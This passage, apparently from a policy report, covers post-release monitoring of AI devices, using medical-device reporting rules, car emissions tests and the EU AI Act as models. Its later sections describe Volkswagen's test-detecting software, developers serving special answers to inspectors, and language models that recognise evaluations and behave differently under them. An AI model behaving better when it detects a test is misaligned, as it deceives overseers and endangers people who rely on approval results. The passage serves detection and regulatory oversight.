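A black-box comparison misses the effect of the new scanners because the two versions are identical and receive the same images. A fixed set of old test scans also misses it, since an unchanged device gets the same score on them however much the patients and equipment have changed. Detecting the problem requires recent cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a different mix of patients can degrade a model's performance and that the decline can go unnoticed for months.

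If results get worse, the developer can find the cause by running the approved version on the same recent cases. Suppose the device in service now finds 89% of strokes. If the approved version also finds 89%, the fall is due to changes in the patients or scanners, but if it still finds 92%, the fall is due to the developer's updates. A result of 90.5% would mean that the two causes each account for about half of the fall. This comparison is another reason to make developers keep old versions in working order.

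### Testing cars already on the road

Carmakers have a similar problem with exhaust emissions, because parts wear out while the design stays the same. A car that met the limits when it left the factory may exceed them after 80,000 kilometres, and in-service conformity tests are meant to detect such cars.

Under the EU's Euro 6 rules, which still cover most recent cars on the road, the maker groups similar cars into families and tests cars from each. The authority that granted the approval must also run its own checks each year on at least 5% of a maker's families, and on at least two families if the maker has that many, although this minimum doesn't apply to small manufacturers. The cars tested belong to ordinary owners and must have been in use for at least six months and 15,000 kilometres, but no more than five years or 100,000 kilometres. The tester starts with three cars from a family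 and adds more, up to ten, until the results are clear enough to pass or fail the family. Some tests take place in a laboratory and others on public roads, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust.

The tester excludes cars that their owners have neglected or modified, since the maker is not responsible for those. An authority for AI should be careful about copying this rule, because excluding every hospital that had changed its scanners would discard the evidence the authority most needs. It should count all use within the device's intended purpose and treat use outside that purpose as a separate finding about the hospital.

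In-service conformity covers only emissions, so EU car approval law also requires each member state to carry out *market surveillance* tests, which check vehicles against any applicable safety or environmental rule. Each state must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with two million registrations must therefore run at least 50. If a state runs more than five tests, it must also run full emissions tests equal to at least a fifth of its required minimum. The law separates the people who do market surveillance from those who grant approvals, so that nobody has to find fault with their own decision.

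Fifty tests a year cannot cover every model on sale, let alone every requirement, but the minimum stops a government from saving money by doing no tests at all. The EU AI Act gives national authorities the power to test high-risk systems but sets no minimum. A minimum for AI would be better based on how many people use a service and how many versions its developer releases than on registrations, because a hosted service has no units to register.

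### Reports from automated vehicles

A few dozen tests will rarely reveal a dangerous mistake that a driving system makes in unusual traffic, so regulators also rely on reports from the maker. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver may stop watching. The maker must monitor safety-related incidents caused by the system, correct any gaps they reveal, and report critical incidents, such as collisions, to the approval authority. The original text sets no deadline in days for these reports.

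The same regulation requires the car to record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For each event, an investigator must be able to identify the R157SWIN or the software versions present at the time. The investigator can therefore tell which software was in use even if the car has since been updated.

This is the most useful idea in the vehicle rules for anyone monitoring a hosted AI service. If the triage assistant stored its configuration code, f3927ad4, with every answer, a nurse who reported bad advice could attach the code to the report. Without the code, the developer has to infer the patient's version from the date, region and account type, and may get it wrong if several versions were running.

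UN Regulation No. 171, on assistance systems that leave the driver responsible, requires the maker to give notice of serious events and to report to the authority at least once a year on how the system is performing. In 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, including vehicles without a driver. It combines an audit of the maker's safety management with a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. After approval, the maker has to monitor its vehicles in service and report serious occurrences and the fleet's performance over time.

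The periodic reports matter because a list of crashes means little without the distance driven. Ten crashes might be a good record over 100 million kilometres but a terrible one over 100,000. AI developers should likewise report how many requests each version answered.

### Surveillance plans and deadlines for medical devices

EU device law makes *post-market surveillance* part of the maker's quality management system. Before a device goes on sale, the maker writes a plan for collecting and analysing data on its quality, performance and safety. The plan covers complaints, scientific literature, reports from users and information about similar devices. It should also set indicators and threshold values that would lead the maker to reconsider whether the benefits outweigh the risks. For the stroke device, one such trigger might be a sensitivity below 90% over the latest 500 confirmed strokes.

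Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices then summarise the results in a *periodic safety update report*. The report is due at least every year for the two highest risk classes and at least every two years for the class below them. The report includes the number of devices sold and, where practicable, how often people use them.

The maker must notify the authorities of a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This *trend reporting* comes closest to a rule against slow decline, because no single event has to be serious, but it only covers incidents that somebody has noticed.

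The United States has no general requirement for a surveillance plan, though the FDA can order a maker to study a particular device after release. Within 30 days, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and has long published them in a database called MAUDE.

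Adverse event reporting systems work best when a device fails visibly, as when a nurse sees that an infusion pump has stopped. If the stroke device clears a scan that shows a stroke, the doctor sees a normal result, and the patient may get the right diagnosis days later at another hospital. Staff there may not know that an AI device read the first scan. Even if they do, one missed stroke is consistent with a sensitivity of 92%, which allows for eight misses in every hundred strokes. Adverse event reports therefore tend to miss a gradual decline in performance, the gap that *AEGIS* pointed out.

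### Recalls and incident reports for AI devices

The largest study of AI device recalls, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, started with 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of these devices accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, according to the Thai news site PostToday (2026). Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

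About 6% of the devices had a recall, and those that did averaged three each. The early recalls suggest that testing before authorisation missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use. But the 43% figure probably overstates how early devices fail, because many AI devices are new, and a device that reached the market in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the researchers looked. The lack of recalls for the other 890 devices is also weak evidence that they work well, because a recall happens only after somebody finds a fault.

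Studies of incident reports show how hard it is to learn anything from them about the AI itself:

| Study | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2023) | 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning | About four-fifths involved problems with acquiring the data that the software analysed |
| Handley, Krevat, Fong and Ratwani (2024) | 429 reports on AI-enabled devices | 25% possibly related to AI; 35% had too little information to judge |
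| Babic, Cohen, Stern, Li and Ouellet (2025) | Reports on about 950 devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 | A handful of products produced most of the reports |

For 148 of the 429 reports in the study by Handley and colleagues, reviewers could not tell whether the AI had anything to do with the event. Another 173 reports had no apparent connection with the AI. Many AI-enabled devices are large machines in which an algorithm does one task, so a report about an "AI device" may concern a fault elsewhere in the machine, such as a broken cable.

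The finding by Lyell and colleagues fits the example of the new scanners, since bad input can cause a failure even if nobody has changed the algorithm. But the true share of failures that begin with the input could be much lower than they reported, because a blurred image is easy to notice and report, whereas an algorithm's misreading of a clear image may go unnoticed.

Babic and colleagues concluded that the FDA's system was inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices after release. One reason is that a few products can account for a large share of reports because of diligent reporting as easily as because of danger. A maker of home test kits with millions of users will receive many complaints, while nobody will report problems with a hospital algorithm that goes unchecked.

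According to PostToday, the Reuters investigation also described individual reports, including allegations that heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms and that ultrasound software misidentified parts of a fetus. The FDA warns that a report does not prove that the device caused the event. These reports are a reason to investigate, but they do not measure how often such errors happen.

The worst gap for someone checking versions is that incident records seldom identify the software precisely. A report may give a brand name and model number but not the exact version, and there is no field for a configuration hash. If reports about a device double, an outsider often cannot tell whether the cause was an update, use on different patients, or higher sales. The records would be far more useful if each report included the configuration hash and the number of cases that version had handled.

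### The UK's plan for staged authorisation

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission on AI in September 2025. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that an accompanying call for evidence drew 761 responses and that 73% of respondents did not think the existing rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. The respondents chose to take part, so they may well have been more dissatisfied than most people in the field.

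The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants the regulator to authorise new AI models in stages, much as British learner drivers must display an "L-plate" and drive under supervision. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions. The developer would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in practice.

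The commission also recommends monitoring AI devices continuously while they are in use, and letting the public search for safety information about a particular device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that makers would report on performance more regularly and have a defined way to report that a device was getting worse. The commission would improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and health workers report problems with medicines and devices, and introduce fines for makers that break the law. It also wants contracts between makers and hospitals to set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff are not left with all the monitoring.

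Staged authorisation would help with the problem of the new scanners, because the regulator would see results from some real hospitals before the device spread to the rest. It would help less with updates. If a developer released a new version every month during a six-month supervised stage, the evidence would come from six versions, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation to the sixth, which had been in use for only a month. The developer should either freeze the device during the supervised stage or make only changes that the regulator has agreed to in advance.

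Some devices would also have no independent baseline. The commission found that many makers of AI devices classify their own products as Class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without outside review. Monitoring can show that such a product has become worse, but not that it was good enough when it was registered. The commission suggests that some of these products may need more oversight before anyone uses them.

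The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices, and a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027. However, the government committed only to exploring staged authorisation.

The MHRA has been testing some of the methods in AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with a few companies on problems that existing rules handle badly. The second phase ended in March 2026 and involved seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants. One of its three themes covered change control plans and post-market surveillance, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The third phase, which opened for applications in October, concentrates on surveillance and managing devices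 throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

Money and staff may be the harder problem. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale required. Someone has to confirm each diagnosis before it can be used to assess a device, and in most hospitals that person is a busy doctor.

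### The FDA's work on devices that change after authorisation

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics included data sources, monitoring tools and the triggers for reassessing a device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as systems that write answers to doctors' questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach based on how countries train and license doctors. The FDA would first test a device's medical knowledge and safety on standard questions, then confirm the results in clinical conditions, and keep checking the device in service. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how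 much harm a wrong output could do.

The paper suggests three ways to check a device after authorisation: periodic tests on standard questions, clinician review of a sample of its outputs, and monitoring for signs of declining performance. The tests would reveal whether new weights had made the device worse, but not whether its patients had changed. Clinicians reviewing recent outputs could notice either problem, but their time is expensive and they sometimes disagree. An authority needs at least the tests and the clinician review.

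Lenz identifies a gap in the FDA's quality system regulation. Design changes trigger new verification after release, but a device that uses generative AI may drift without any distinct change by its maker. For example, if the maker built the device on another company's model and requests that model by an alias, the supplier can replace it overnight. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026) notes that makers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own.

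The discussion paper also raises the idea of *device master files* for such models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information, which device makers can refer to without seeing it. A model developer could use one to tell the FDA what each snapshot consists of and when it will be retired. That would help only if the developer also had to report changes promptly, and developers of general-purpose models might refuse to take part.

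The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Caution is reasonable, because monitoring protects patients only if the FDA can act on a bad result, and the new monitoring duties might need legislation. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves the question of legal authority open and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* reviewed the responses, and commenters disagreed widely about what it should do.

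### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Once its postponed rules apply, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The developer must write a monitoring plan and actively collect performance data throughout the system's lifetime to judge whether it still complies with the Act. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, following the developer's instructions, and tell the developer about risks and serious incidents.

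A *serious incident* is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The developer has to report it once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits closely follow those for medical devices:

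| Event | EU device law | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed | No separate deadline |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days | 30 days | 15 days |

Medical device makers will continue to report incidents under the device rules, and will report under the AI Act only incidents that involve fundamental rights.

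A developer investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is especially important for systems that change quickly. Developers of hosted systems feel a strong urge to alter them at once, and doing so is often right. OpenAI began to restore the old GPT-4o within three days of completing its update, and users would not have wanted it to wait 15 days. A developer can protect both users and evidence by saving a full copy of the faulty configuration before replacing it.

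High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which developers and users have to store for at least six months. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications. Unlike Regulation No. 157, which covers automated driving, the Act does not expressly require each entry to record the configuration that produced an answer. Without that information, the authority may be able to tell from a log what went wrong and when, but not which version was responsible.

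Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days. But these duties apply only to serious harm. An update that made a chatbot slightly more flattering to 500 million people would probably not count until somebody connected it to a particular injury, and by then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

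### How long it takes to notice a fall from 92% to 89%

The stroke device's approved sensitivity is 92%, and the new scanners have reduced it to 89%. A group of hospitals confirms 200 strokes a month. The group wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time if sensitivity is still 92%, and that has 80% power to detect the fall to 89%. The test is *one-sided* because only a fall matters.

If $p_0$ is the approved sensitivity and $p_1$ the reduced one, the number of confirmed strokes needed is approximately

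$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. With $p_0 = 0.92$ and $p_1 = 0.89$,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.271 + 0.842 \times 0.313}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 560.$$

At 200 strokes a month, collecting 560 takes nearly three months. The device would miss about 45 of them if nothing had changed and about 62 if its sensitivity had fallen, and the hospitals would raise the alarm at roughly 56 misses. After such a fall, about 17 more patients would have had a stroke missed by the time the test was complete, and the test would still fail to detect the problem one time in five.

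Larger falls are much quicker to detect:

| Sensitivity falls from 92% to | Confirmed strokes needed | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,220 | 6 months |
| 89% | 560 | Nearly 3 months |
| 87% | 213 | About a month |
| 82% | 60 | 9 days |

These times assume that the version stays the same. If the developer releases a new version every month, each one handles 200 strokes, and the same test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a fall to 89%. With weekly releases, each version handles about 46 strokes and the chance drops to roughly one in eight. With daily releases, each handles six or seven, which is too few to draw any conclusion.

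The hospitals can still combine the results of successive versions and check whether the overall service has fallen below 92%. This protects patients from a lasting decline but does not identify which of 90 daily versions began it. The developer would have to run stored versions on the same confirmed cases to find out. A version that performed badly for one day and was then replaced would go unnoticed, so the tests before each release have to catch more of the faults when updates are frequent.

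Pooling results from hospitals also saves time. Ten such groups would confirm 2,000 strokes a month and could detect the fall to 89% in little more than a week, while a single hospital might take a year. This is a good argument for making the developer or the regulator collect results from all customers.

But combined results can hide a local failure. Suppose only one of the ten groups buys the new scanners, and sensitivity there drops to 72%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 90%, a drop that takes about 18 days to detect even with 2,000 strokes a month. The group with the new scanners could detect its own drop after about 17 strokes, or less than three days. The regulator should therefore check each site as well as the total, though more comparisons will bring more false alarms unless it sets a stricter threshold for each.

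All these calculations assume that the hospitals eventually discover every stroke, including those the device missed. That is reasonable if a radiologist reads every scan anyway. But if doctors investigate only the patients the device flags, nearly all the confirmed strokes will be ones it found, and its sensitivity will seem close to 100% however many strokes it misses.

To avoid this, doctors have to review a random sample of the scans that the device cleared. At a sensitivity of 89%, the device misses 22 strokes a month. Reviewing one in ten cleared scans would find about two of those strokes, so an estimate from that sample would be very rough, and a small decline would take much longer than three months to detect.

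The hospitals can look for earlier warnings that need no diagnosis, such as a change in image quality or in the share of scans that the device flags. If that share drops in the week after new scanners arrive, the cause might be the scanners or fewer strokes that week. A doctor can find out by reviewing the next few hundred cleared scans straight away.

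## Catching systems that behave differently under inspection

Tests before approval, spot checks and monitoring are most reliable when a product behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. For years, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test.

### How the cars recognised the test

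In a laboratory emissions test, the car stays in place with its wheels turning on rollers while the driver follows a published speed profile. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and lets any laboratory repeat it, but carmakers also know exactly what the car will be doing.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from engine software and leaked technical documents. The software compared the distance the car had covered with the distance it would have covered at that moment in a known test. Let $d(t)$ be the distance after $t$ seconds, and let $L_j(t)$ and $U_j(t)$ be the lower and upper limits for test profile $j$. A car that started in test mode stayed in it as long as at least one profile satisfied

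$$L_j(s) \le d(s) \le U_j(s) \quad \text{for every } s \le t.$$

Once the car's driving no longer fit any profile, the software switched to road mode and the car polluted more. A few other conditions, such as an unusual engine temperature at the start, also ruled out a test. In unclear cases, the software stayed in test mode, because using that mode on the road only made the car cleaner for a while, whereas using road mode during a test could have exposed the fraud.

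Volkswagen had commercial reasons for the second mode. Full pollution control wore out the soot filter too quickly in some cars. In the larger models it used more AdBlue, a fluid that helps remove nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the exhaust, and a bigger AdBlue tank would have taken up luggage space.

According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen later agreed to with the US Department of Justice, engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They changed the software to start in road mode and to check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers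 that it was an improvement. An inspector who only checked that Volkswagen had announced and recorded the update would have found nothing wrong.

### What the road measurements found

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars sold in the United States, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). In spring 2013 the team drove the cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. California's air regulator also tested the two Volkswagens among them in its laboratory.

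Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results:

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No laboratory result reported | Within the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

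The road tests began with warm engines, which normally produce less NOx than cold ones, so cold starts could not explain the gap. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements could not show why the Volkswagens did so badly.

California's regulator took more than a year to find out. It kept asking for an explanation, and Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In March 2015, staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured the regulator that its larger engines did not have the problem. The regulator approved the engines the next day, although they also had a defeat device. The regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August, an employee ignored instructions and told the regulator that the cars treated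 their exhaust differently on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

The Department of Justice counted about 585,000 affected cars in the United States, while EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives about 590,000. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. The EPA page puts the emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

### Every car matched its approved type

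Volkswagen sold cars with the same kind of software as the cars it submitted for testing. They would have passed a conformity of production check, which compares new cars with the approved type, and they would have passed the laboratory test again, as the Jetta and Passat did in California. If an authority had stored a hash of the approved engine software, the hash would have matched too. The PIP implants, by contrast, contained a different material from the approved ones, so an unannounced inspection could expose them.

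However, the cars did not match their paperwork. American rules required Volkswagen to list and justify every function that senses driving conditions and changes the emission controls. Scientific American reports that the company left the cheating software out of its application. An inspector could have discovered the omission by comparing the application with the code, but only with access to the code and the skill to read it. According to the European Parliament's inquiry, the EU required makers of heavy vehicles to disclose such functions, but not makers of cars.

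European authorities also had evidence from cars on the road. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. The cars' NOx emissions averaged about seven times the Euro 6 limit, according to a parliamentary motion published by Greens/EFA. But no national authority searched for defeat devices, EUbusiness reports. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, says Germany's approval authority admitted that it did no independent production checks or road tests. The gap between test results and ordinary use was so familiar that nobody treated it as a sign of cheating.

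An AI authority could approve a system that behaves differently under inspection, and a perfect manifest would not reveal it. If the approved configuration already contains a rule for recognising tests, or a model that has learned to recognise them, every later copy will match it. The authority needs to look for such behaviour before it approves the system, and then compare how the system behaves in tests and in ordinary use.

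### The reforms and whether they worked

Since September 2017, the EU has also required new types of car to pass a road test, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust in ordinary traffic. The rules at first allowed NOx emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU later tightened this to 1.43 and then 1.1 times. An expert group had been preparing the test before the Volkswagen scandal, which sped up the reform.

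The EU also required independent checks. According to the European Court of Auditors, member states must now test cars already in circulation, and the European Commission can test vehicles itself and withdraw approvals. Since 2016, carmakers have had to describe their emission control strategies to the approval authority and justify any that make the controls less effective. This makes an inspector's job easier, but it depends on the carmaker's honesty. The United States already required such disclosure when Volkswagen applied for approval.

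The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and it refused to tell carmakers which extra tests it would run. In January 2017, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight software functions in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, after the new tests revealed high emissions in normal driving.

Roadside measurements in Europe show that diesel cars approved under the road test emit far less NOx than earlier Euro 6 diesels. This is good evidence that the test made cars cleaner, but weaker evidence that cheating has stopped, because a car can be much cleaner than its predecessors and still emit less during a test than in ordinary driving. The auditors' 2019 paper did not assess whether the reforms had solved the problem. *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain* reports their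 warnings that makers might find ways around the new tests and that high costs might limit independent testing.

Contag and colleagues' program searches engine software for defeat devices. It analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen engine software, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406. However, it looks for Volkswagen's particular design. The device the researchers found in a Fiat 500X had a different design that used a timer, which works because official tests are short. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) proposes a seven-step series of vehicle tests that does not require reading the code.

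Reading the code would help less with a language model, because its weights are billions of numbers and no method can reliably find a habit such as "behave better during tests" among them. But an auditor can read the routing rules, filters and system prompt. A developer that wanted to treat inspectors differently might well put the rule there, so the auditor should ask what each routing rule is for.

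### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the downloadable model.

Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version differed from the released model, and changed its rules. The released model ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

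The tested version of Maverick had different weights from the one the public received, which is easier to catch than Volkswagen's method of making the same car behave differently under test. If LMArena had required a hash of the tested weights, anybody could have compared it with the hash of the download. Users of a hosted model have no file to compare, so a leaderboard would need a signed hardware report from both the tested system and the public one.

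### Testers who get special treatment and models that recognise tests

A developer could also recognise an inspector and serve that person the approved version while everybody else gets another. Uber did something similar in 2014. It identified the accounts of officials in Portland, Oregon, who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally, and showed those officials a false version of its taxi app. Although the officials were using the same app as everyone else, they could learn little from it about the service the public received.

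Ristea and Mavroudis describe a related risk, in which a developer changes a system and tunes the new version so that it still gives the old answers to questions the developer expects testers to ask. They conclude that no test based only on questions and answers can catch a developer that has prepared for those questions. Outsiders don't know whether any developer has done this.

The third possibility doesn't require the developer to be dishonest. A model may learn during training what tests look like and behave differently when it encounters one. In a 2025 study, Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed leading models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%.

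Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then changes its behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that this can happen. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. This finding concerns a model that is more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at telling tests from ordinary use.

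Hashes and attestation would not reveal this problem, because the approved model really is running. The difference lies in how it behaves.

### Four remedies

The table shows which remedies can catch each kind of difference.

| Remedy | Different version sent for testing | Special answers for known testers | Model that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user accounts | Yes, if compared with the tested version | Yes, while the accounts stay secret | Only if the questions look real |
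| Secret, changing questions | Only if also put to the public service | Catches tuning to known questions | Only if the questions look real |
| Comparison with real use | Yes | Yes | Yes, for common behaviour |
| Protection for staff | If staff know | If staff know | If staff have noticed |

The authority sends its questions through accounts that look like any other customer's. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the location, internet address, account and pattern of use, since a developer could use any of these to recognise a tester. The questions for a statistical comparison often cost less than a dollar, and most of the expense is staff time to open accounts and keep them looking normal. The authority may also need legal permission to use accounts under other names.

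An authority can't sign up for a product sold only to hospitals, such as the triage assistant. It would need a hospital to lend it an account and mix the test questions with those from patients. If the authority quotes a bad answer in a formal finding, the developer can search its logs for that answer and identify the account, which is then no longer useful for covert testing. The authority therefore needs replacement accounts ready before it issues the finding.

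**Secret, changing questions.** Carder and colleagues suggested testing cars with "surprise" or regularly updated driving cycles, and the European Parliament called for some unpredictability in approval and in-service tests. Ristea and Mavroudis propose a similar scheme for AI, with a public set of questions that anyone can use to repeat the test and a private set that changes over time. If a developer has tuned its system to the public set, the public results will stay the same while the private results shift.

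Suppose the approved triage assistant scores 90% on both sets, each with 500 questions. After an update it still scores 90% on the public set but only 82% on the private one. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{500} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of eight. The authority still has to put the same private questions to the approved version.

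Writing the questions takes the most work. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to write and check each case, 500 cases take 125 hours. Sending a question to the developer's servers reveals it to the developer, so the authority has to keep paying for new ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to challenge an unfair question. The authority could address this by publishing each set after retiring it.

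An authority can check whether a system behaves differently under inspection by comparing its answers in a test with its answers in real use. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. The hospital supplies 500 recent messages from patients with chest pain, along with the assistant's answers. The authority removes the patients' names and sends the same messages through its official test account. If the assistant sent 90% of these patients to the emergency team in ordinary use but sends 98% during the test, differences between patients can't explain the gap. The service may be treating the test account differently, or the model may be reacting to the test.

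The authority should repeat the messages in ordinary use as well, because a model's answers vary, and it must check that the developer has not released an update in between. Doctors also have to judge which answers were right, which takes 25 hours at three minutes per message. The patients' messages are sensitive, so the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing them and must remove names and any other details that could identify somebody. The hospital should supply the logs from its own computers, because a dishonest developer could edit the copies on the developer's servers.

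Five hundred messages will reveal a difference of eight points but not a dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If the model treats everything in the test account as ordinary use, the two sets of answers will match even though the model behaves differently in more obvious tests. The authority should therefore also send the messages in the format of its approval tests.

**Protection for staff who report.** Volkswagen engineers knew about the software nine years before regulators did. They raised objections with supervisors who wanted the project to continue. As the company prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. A confidential route to the regulator in 2006 might have stopped the fraud before the first car went on sale.

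A whistleblowing route costs little compared with testing. The authority needs a secure way to receive reports, people who can understand them, and the power to penalise retaliation. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, but it probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported an unapproved change to a hospital's triage prompt. An authority could require protection for people who make such reports as a condition of approval.

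Legal protection can't restore a career in a small industry, and some employees will stay silent even with it. Others may misunderstand a harmless routing rule or report it out of spite, so the authority has to check each report against the release records and the running system. Employees also can't report model behavior that nobody at the company has noticed.

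## Responding when the system does not match

An alarm may come from a hash check, a statistical test, a run of bad results or an employee's report. It gives the authority a reason to investigate, but it seldom proves that the developer broke the rules.

### From the alarm to a decision

Suppose the authority's daily black-box test flags the triage assistant on a Saturday. A sensible order of work is:

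1. Save the questions and answers, and order the developer to keep its logs and a copy of every configuration that served requests that day.
2. Repeat the test with new questions.
3. Compare the answers with every permitted configuration, and check that the reference answers came from the same host, settings and document collection.
4. Demand the release record and the manifest for the time of the first alarm.
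5. Compare that manifest with the approved one, row by row, to identify the changed component.
6. Have a doctor judge the risk, and test the change on the kinds of patient it concerns.
7. Decide what the developer must do, and by when.

In this case, the manifest shows that only the system prompt has changed. A doctor who reads the two prompts side by side finds the word "severe" and sees the danger at once.

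Production checks on cars begin similarly. European Union rules require carmakers to allow for normal industrial variation when they analyse test results, and to take further samples after a failure. But if an AI system's first answers are plainly dangerous, the authority should restrict the service immediately and complete the other steps afterwards.

### False accusations and missed changes

If forbidden changes are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose an authority runs 10,000 tests, and the service has a forbidden change in 100 of them. A test that detects 77% of changes and has a 5% false-alarm rate produces 77 real alarms and 495 false ones. If the authority repeats each test that raised an alarm, about 60 real alarms and 25 false ones remain. If it announced violations based on these results alone, it would be wrong nearly three times in ten, so it needs to check the release record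 first.

Repeating the test doesn't help if the reference answers came from a different host. Together AI and Groq may run *gpt-oss-120b* at different numerical precision, so someone who collected answers from one and tested the other might find a difference every time, even if neither host had changed anything.

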